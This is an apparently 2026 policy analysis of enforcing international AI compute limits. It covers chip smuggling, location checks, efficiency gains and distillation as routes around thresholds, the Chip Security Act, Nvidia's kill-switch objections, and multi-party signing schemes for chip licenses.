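The 2% figure also depends on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that chip sales keep growing. Governments strict enough to limit training might also slow chip production, and if the stock grew by only 20% a year, unlocked chips would still make up 48% of it after four years. The other is that locked chips can start shipping now. At current growth, each year of delay multiplies the unlocked stock by 2.6.

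Authorities would therefore have to find the old chips and watch them. This is easier because ownership is concentrated and much of the hardware is in very large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the institute's public tracker covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A government with access to sales records could probably find more, but chips that someone had already hidden would be the hardest to find.

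### Smuggled chips and location checks

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, and some of the servers may have held other kinds of chip. If the estimate is right, the money would buy roughly 70,000 H100s with their servers, which could do 10^24 FLOP in about four hours.

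Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for some overseas cloud companies on November 30, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries in the region, where Chinese companies have rented computing power.

One published way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the owner may have a bad connection. Scher and Thiergart warn that a thief who extracted the key could answer from anywhere.

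Rahman expects that if most chips reported their locations, a large group that stopped reporting would alert the authorities to an evasion attempt. But Nvidia's requirement covers only some cloud companies and does nothing about chips that smugglers have already moved.

### What the same limit buys two years later

The usual estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Rahman still used that figure in 2026, as did Seferis and Fist. For a world that restricts AI research, Rahman uses a factor of 1.5 a year, which came from correspondence with the writers of MIRI's draft, not from measurement.

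| Time after the limit is set | What 10^24 FLOP is worth in today's terms, at 3 times a year | The same at 1.5 times a year | Limit that would hold ability constant, at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 years | 8.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After two years at the faster rate, a lawful run would be equivalent to one using nearly three times the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3, and after four years it would exceed the estimate for GPT-5. The gate would have failed to limit what people cared about, even though it refused every oversized job.

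Better chips make evasion cheaper too. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If both trends continued, a run that costs $700,000 today would cost about $35,000 in two years. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a RAND model to show how falling costs give a steadily growing number of actors a private incentive to acquire a dangerous ability.

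Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else has already used. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who showed that a developer could train a "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never release it, and sell only a distilled model that stayed below it. A hard limit would make the new teacher illegal, but developers could still distill good models that already exist. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best openly published models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months since January.

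Suppose a published model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which MIRI's draft would not count as training. Training a new model with 20 billion parameters on that text would take another 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve that run, but it would use only about an eighth of the permitted compute, and the total would leave out the compute used to train the published model.

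A developer can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. A gate that covers only training runs would not limit this. Rahman notes that increasing inference compute by some multiple can have the same effect as increasing training compute by some multiple. Inference is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work.

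### Replies, and what each would cost

The simplest response is to set the limit low enough to leave a margin for these routes, but this would catch more harmless work. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the level that would hold ability roughly constant after four years, costs about $7,000 at the assumed rental price, which a university laboratory or small company could afford. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds enough to stop attacks with miniature AI systems would significantly disrupt ordinary academic and business uses.

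Regulators could instead lower the limit in stages, using the expert panel and ability tests that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The evidence would always come late, because somebody has to train the more efficient model first, and a developer with a secret method would not publish its scores. If the panel met once a year and took six months to act, the limit could be about five times too loose just before a change. A fixed annual cut would be faster, but companies would have to plan long projects around a falling limit. Regulators may also face pressure to raise legal thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which makes sense for a rule meant to single out the largest models but would be wrong for a limit on ability.

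To deal with small sites, Rahman recommends a combination of ordinary measures:

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
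| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He would use the first four and reject the last two. The memory rule closes a gap in MIRI's draft, which measures clusters only by speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed and suit distributed training well. Rahman estimates that the rule would force an evader to run about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half. More sites also need more staff, any of whom might report the project for a reward. Workstations with four to eight chips would stay exempt.

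The table rates the burden as low, which may be optimistic for inspections. If just 1% of 15 million chips were in groups of 16, there would be more than 9,000 sites. Rahman's precedent is the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's nuclear facilities, and at that pace, inspecting every site would take about 500 years. Inspectors would have to choose targets using tips, purchase records and intelligence, so governments would collect far more information about who buys computers. Inspectors would also have to raid several sites at once, because training with the newest distributed methods can continue after some sites are lost.

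Research restrictions address the cause of the falling costs. MIRI's draft would restrict work that advances AI toward superintelligence or undermines verification, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Work that undermines verification would presumably include better methods for distributed training, which companies also want for ordinary reasons, such as spreading a run over several data centers when one power grid cannot supply it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Research is much harder to observe than a data center, since a new algorithm may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

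Some advocates aim only to delay evaders. Seferis and Fist count their method as a success if it forces an evader to take three years or more, because by then the frontier will have moved on and the secret model will be outdated. But this reasoning depends on the frontier continuing to move, which a strict limit is meant to stop. Rahman makes the same point with a formula for how long a training run can last before one started later, with better chips, methods and funding, would overtake it. The maximum is four and a half months at current rates of progress but about two years under MIRI's restrictions, so slow, secret runs would become more worthwhile.

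The restrictions would also make each obstacle last longer. Rahman estimates that spreading a run of 10^25 FLOP over small sites roughly triples its cost. If training methods and chips keep improving at current rates, costs fall by a factor of three in about nine months, which cancels the increase. At the slower rates he assumes under the treaty, the same fall takes about two years and five months. The length of delay governments need depends on what they want to do with it. Scher and colleagues want time to make AI safe, which they think could take decades, and they estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

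## Who holds the switch: what governments and chip makers have said and done

If the United States and China agreed on a compute limit and enforced it with locked chips, someone would have to hold the keys that sign the licenses. Governments and companies have argued about that power since 2025, but mostly about its use against chip smuggling and hardly ever about its use to limit training. Several of them have acted in ways that don't fit well with what they say.

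### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track their users or be disabled remotely.

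In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August, Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and argued that they never should. It called a kill switch a single point of failure that hackers or a hostile state could use against machines everywhere. Nvidia argued that good security uses several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot bring down a whole system. It noted that CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems all depend on its processors. It also rejected the comparison with phones that can be wiped remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature, and said a switch controlled by someone else is more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

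The single-point argument is strong against any scheme with one authorizer. Petrie's design puts thousands of locks on each chip so that breaking one doesn't unlock the chip, but in his main design they all rely on the same signing authority. Some of Nvidia's examples are weaker, because CNAS wants operating licenses mainly on data-center chips. That would leave out a scanner with its own processor, but not a hospital that rents computing from a data center.

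Nvidia already holds the kind of key it warns about, because only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips. A thief with that key could sign firmware that disables the chips. Customers would still have to install that firmware, so the danger is smaller than with an expiring license, which disables the chip if the customer does nothing.

Much of Nvidia's objection is about consent. Better engineering cannot resolve that part, because a compute limit has to work even when the chips' owners do not consent.

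### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cites the precedent of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip scrambled calls and data, but every message carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field" so that the government could obtain the chip's key and listen in. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a serious flaw in this field. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and political support for it disappeared, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

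The researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that users could forge the access field, keep the strong encryption and leave the government unable to read their messages. The flaw did not let strangers listen in. A check of only 16 bits protected the field, so a forger had at most 65,536 possibilities to try. The equivalent for a license lock would be an owner forging a license, which Petrie's 128-bit nonces and standard signatures make far harder. The Clipper flaw is a good reason to let outsiders examine a design before anybody relies on it.

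The two devices also pose different risks to their owners. Clipper gave the government access to what people said. A license lock doesn't read data, so a stolen license key wouldn't expose any. But whoever controls the licenses can stop the owner's work, which Clipper's key-holders could not do.

Clipper's commercial failure is the more useful comparison, because buyers could choose phones without it, and buyers of AI chips may be able to choose suppliers without locks. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if customers come to associate American chips with built-in enforcement, even if the rival products are no better. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law thinks some countries might turn to Chinese firms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that China cannot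 meet world demand, which limits those countries' choices for now.

### What importing countries have to fear

A country that imports locked chips would depend on a foreign authorizer to keep its hospitals, banks and laboratories running. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of any technical difficulty, because many states would refuse to give one party that much leverage. For most importers, that refusal is an analyst's prediction. China's summons is the clearest case of a government acting on the fear of such dependence.

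American conduct in 2026 gave importers some reason to worry. In June the government's export controls led Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, including users in allied countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 applies to hardware that is already installed. An overseas data center may need a license before it starts using its advanced chips to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The rule acts as a government gate, but it depends on the operator's compliance.

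Chinese companies have been less cautious than their regulator. In mid-November they were rushing to secure Nvidia-powered computing outside China before Washington tightened the rules, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. The American government can cut off access to a rented chip abroad much more easily than to an H20 in Beijing, but the companies evidently accepted that risk to get more compute. Beijing's summons may also have had a commercial motive, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chip makers.

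### What a lock might replace

Supporters of locks compare them with the tools governments use now. In a 2024 working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, CNAS argued that export controls are hard to enforce, vulnerable to shell companies and at risk of becoming too burdensome for honest buyers. A license can instead be withheld from a single owner, which CNAS suggests doing when the owner obtained chips in violation of export rules or refuses a legally required check.

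The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar argument for location checks. If a government cannot tell where chips go, it must either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, which the group puts at 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The restrictions that the Commerce Department plans for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are an example of the first choice, and they would affect lawful buyers too. The 2025 text of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* suggested that partner countries could get larger and faster shipments once chips had security mechanisms, but nothing in the later text requires the department to relax its controls.

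An earlier draft of the Match Act, a bill in Congress on chipmaking equipment, would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current version would instead require them to get American permission, Eastland reports. This is milder than a ban, but it would also give Washington a new form of control, because officials could stop issuing the permits.

MIRI's draft treaty allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. MIRI also considered shared hardware locks. Disabling the chips of a state that left the treaty by withholding signatures would be far less dangerous than bombing them. Under the draft, the inspectors' veto would also apply to the two countries whose inspectors hold it.

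Petrie and colleagues want the same symmetry in the rules enforced on the chip. Changing those rules would require signatures from several major states, so even the most powerful could not easily abandon the agreement alone, and smaller states could have more trust in its promises. They accept that a worldwide system of compute controls could be badly abused and that states might see it as violating their sovereignty.

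Petrie and colleagues concede that a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave their scheme by making unlocked chips again. A state that imports its chips could not, so shared locks would bind countries without factories most tightly, although the limit is meant mainly for the leading AI powers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The American bill at the center of this dispute deals with where chips are, and would not limit what they compute. Huizenga (2026) offered a version of it in June as an amendment to the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

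The mechanism could be electronic, such as a location check based on signal timing, or it could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site or a statement from a trusted American company that it still controls the chips. The department could set different rules for different regions and buyers. It could also waive the rules, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

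Both sides have overstated what the bill does about kill switches. Under Huizenga's text, nothing directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence would disable a chip outside an approved area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but not requiring them is different from banning them. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, whatever those allow.

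The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. It cited a passage in the 2025 Senate bill that ordered a study of ways to modify the functioning of illicitly acquired chips, but that passage did not require manufacturers to install anything. Huizenga's 2026 text instead calls for studies of how to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use", a phrase broad enough that the department could still study a lock.

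The opponents are right that location checks and off-switches are closely related. If a chip must stop working unless a trusted server confirms its location, whoever runs the server can shut the chip down by not answering, as Petrie and colleagues note. The check that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports has no such rule, and a chip that moved would go on working. Petrie and colleagues suggest two protections for checks that do have the rule. The chip could hide its identity when it asks for confirmation, so that the server could not single it out, and it could accept replies from servers in several countries.

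The bill has become weaker as it has moved through Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first two versions below.

| Version | First mechanisms due | Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Stronger mechanisms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days after enactment | Required | Assessment due after one year, and the department must then require those it finds appropriate |
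| March 2026, House committee | One year | Required | Assessment due after two years, and the department may then require them |
| June 2026, Huizenga's amendment | One year | The department may require them | Same as March 2026 |

If the June text became law this month, the first mechanisms would be due in December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could move chips before the auditors came.

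The bill would help enforce a compute limit only indirectly. The department could keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, and treaty inspectors would want that record. But the mechanisms would not count operations, and the rules would not cover chips inside the United States.

### After the Nvidia scandal

The bill had wide support before November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive then improved its chances of becoming law, but apparently didn't change its content much.

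The U.S. Commerce Department has investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped China evade American export controls on chips.

The Senate's defense bill already included the Chip Security Act when Huang resigned, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The act still had to survive negotiations between the two chambers. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a different chip bill removed at that stage. This time, on December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed. Eastland reports that the bill changed little and that the final text was due within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and Trump has to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have little choice because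 he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*.

Nvidia also changed its conduct on November 30, when it made its tracking software compulsory for some overseas customers. An industry group that includes the company had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The requirement does not contradict Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, since the software tracks chips but does not disable them. It fits less well with the 2025 statement, which supported monitoring software "with the user's knowledge and consent", because customers who must accept tracking to get the chips have little choice about consenting.

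The scandal has led to little progress toward an off-switch. The legislation that gained momentum concerns sales, location, remote access and chipmaking equipment, while Representative Foster's plan to make chips verify a license has still only been announced.

### Stolen, destroyed and withheld keys

Petrie considers the risk that someone could steal the authorizer's signing key. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licenses that chips couldn't tell from real ones. The authorizer might not notice, because its own licenses would still work. Nobody can change the key wired into a finished chip, so authorities would have to find the affected chips and guard or scrap them.

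One of his remedies is to use different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided among 100 keys, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them, which at the speed assumed earlier could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Assigning keys to chips at random, instead of giving each large buyer a single batch, would help. An owner of 10,000 chips would then have only about 100 that any one key could unlock, and those would need almost four months for the same run. The keys would also have to be stored in separate places so that they couldn't all be stolen in one burglary.

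Destroying the key would instead stop the chips permanently once their last licenses ran out. Besides backups, Petrie recommends certified security modules, devices that sign with a key without revealing it.

Even a government that held the key lawfully could use it to coerce others, by refusing licenses to win a trade dispute or threatening to, and cryptography cannot stop the rightful holder from doing this. The best protection is to make refusal less damaging. If only large training runs need a license, a state that is refused one cannot train large new models, but its hospitals' computers keep working. The baseline ruleset described earlier does something similar, and Petrie and colleagues compare it to a "bill of rights" for chip owners. They warn that somebody must decide which work is always allowed, and that a state able to approve its own workloads could undermine the whole agreement.

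### Three signers out of five

Sharing control guards against theft, destruction and coercion. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and a chip accepts a license only if at least three have signed it. A forbidden run gets a license only if three signers are corrupt, careless or robbed, and a lawful run is blocked only if three refuse or lose their keys.

If a license needs m signatures out of n, it takes m wrong approvals to permit a forbidden run and n − m + 1 wrong refusals to block a lawful one. The table assumes five signers who act independently, each with a 5% chance of wrongly approving and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing.

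| Signatures needed | Bad approvals that permit a forbidden run | Chance | Refusals that block a lawful run | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |

A single authorizer with the same weaknesses would make each mistake 5% of the time, so a three-of-five rule makes both mistakes about 40 times rarer. Requiring more than three signatures would guard better against wrongful approval, but it would then take fewer governments to block lawful work.

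These figures hold only if the signers are independent. Three close allies who always acted together would in effect be one signer with a majority, able to license their own forbidden runs and refuse everyone else's. The choice of governments therefore matters more than the arithmetic. Ansari lists it among the open questions about shared control, which has no prototype.

Some states might prefer chips that keep running unless enough signers agree to stop them. A high quorum then makes chips harder to stop instead of harder to run. If a shutdown needs four signatures out of five, three hostile governments cannot stop a lawful data center, but any two governments can protect a forbidden run by declining to sign. If a shutdown needs only two signatures, any two governments can stop a forbidden run, but they can also stop a lawful one.

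An owner could block a stop order, so a scheme of this kind would still need expiring licenses. Each government's servers could sign renewals automatically until that government told them not to. If a license needs two signatures out of five, a shutdown takes four refusals. The same lock can also serve a scheme that requires approval case by case, but chips would then stop if governments did nothing, whereas automatic renewal would keep them running. Counting silence as approval after a deadline would be risky, because an attacker could win approval by cutting off a signer's network.

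The United States and China would probably both insist on a veto, which MIRI's draft gives them. If a license needs both of their signatures and one of the other three, then with the same 5% figures, wrongful approvals fall to about 0.04%, but wrongful refusals rise to almost 10%. That refusal rate may be tolerable for a large training run, which can usually wait, but it would be terrible for a license that covers all work on a chip. A better scheme would require both countries to sign for large runs and accept any two of the five signatures for everything else. The chip would have to tell the two kinds of work apart, which the FlexHEG design aims to do and Petrie's security blocks cannot.

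### One-sided switches and a mutual limit

Nearly everything governments have done so far concerns one country's power over another's chips. The Chip Security Act does not cover chips in the United States, and none of the American bills described earlier would give a foreign government any say over American data centers. These bills are consistent with rejecting mutual limits, but also with simply wanting to stop smuggling. China's regulator objected to a switch that Americans might control, so its summons is little evidence of whether Beijing would accept a switch that it shared.

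Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to estimate when a mutual agreement would hold. It would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, if uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the balance of power. In a rough calculation that values the agreement at 1 and both losing and catastrophe at 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the state would gain almost nothing by cheating.

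The result depends on what governments believe. If a government thought winning was worth three times as much as the balance of power, it would cheat unless its chance of winning was below 37%. Quick detection lowers that chance, so locks and inspections would help. But installing locks would not make a government believe the danger is real, and Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless the major states come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology.

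Governments could also start with arrangements that give nobody else a switch. Chips might only verify how their owners had used them, which would give states no new coercive power. Or each state could lock its own chips to an agreed rule for a fixed period, with no way to unlock them early. If these commitments lasted a year and each state promised to renew three months before expiry, the others would have three months' warning of a departure. The authorizer's key would matter less, because no foreign government would issue licenses.

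Petrie and colleagues suggest that states build up such commitments in turns, each binding some of its chips before the other binds more. Each side could start with a hall of 1,000 chips, worth roughly $30 million at 2025 prices. This would test whether both governments could agree on a design, inspect each other's hardware and not tamper with the lock. Such an offer would be much better evidence about a mutual limit than any export rule, but no government is known to have made one.
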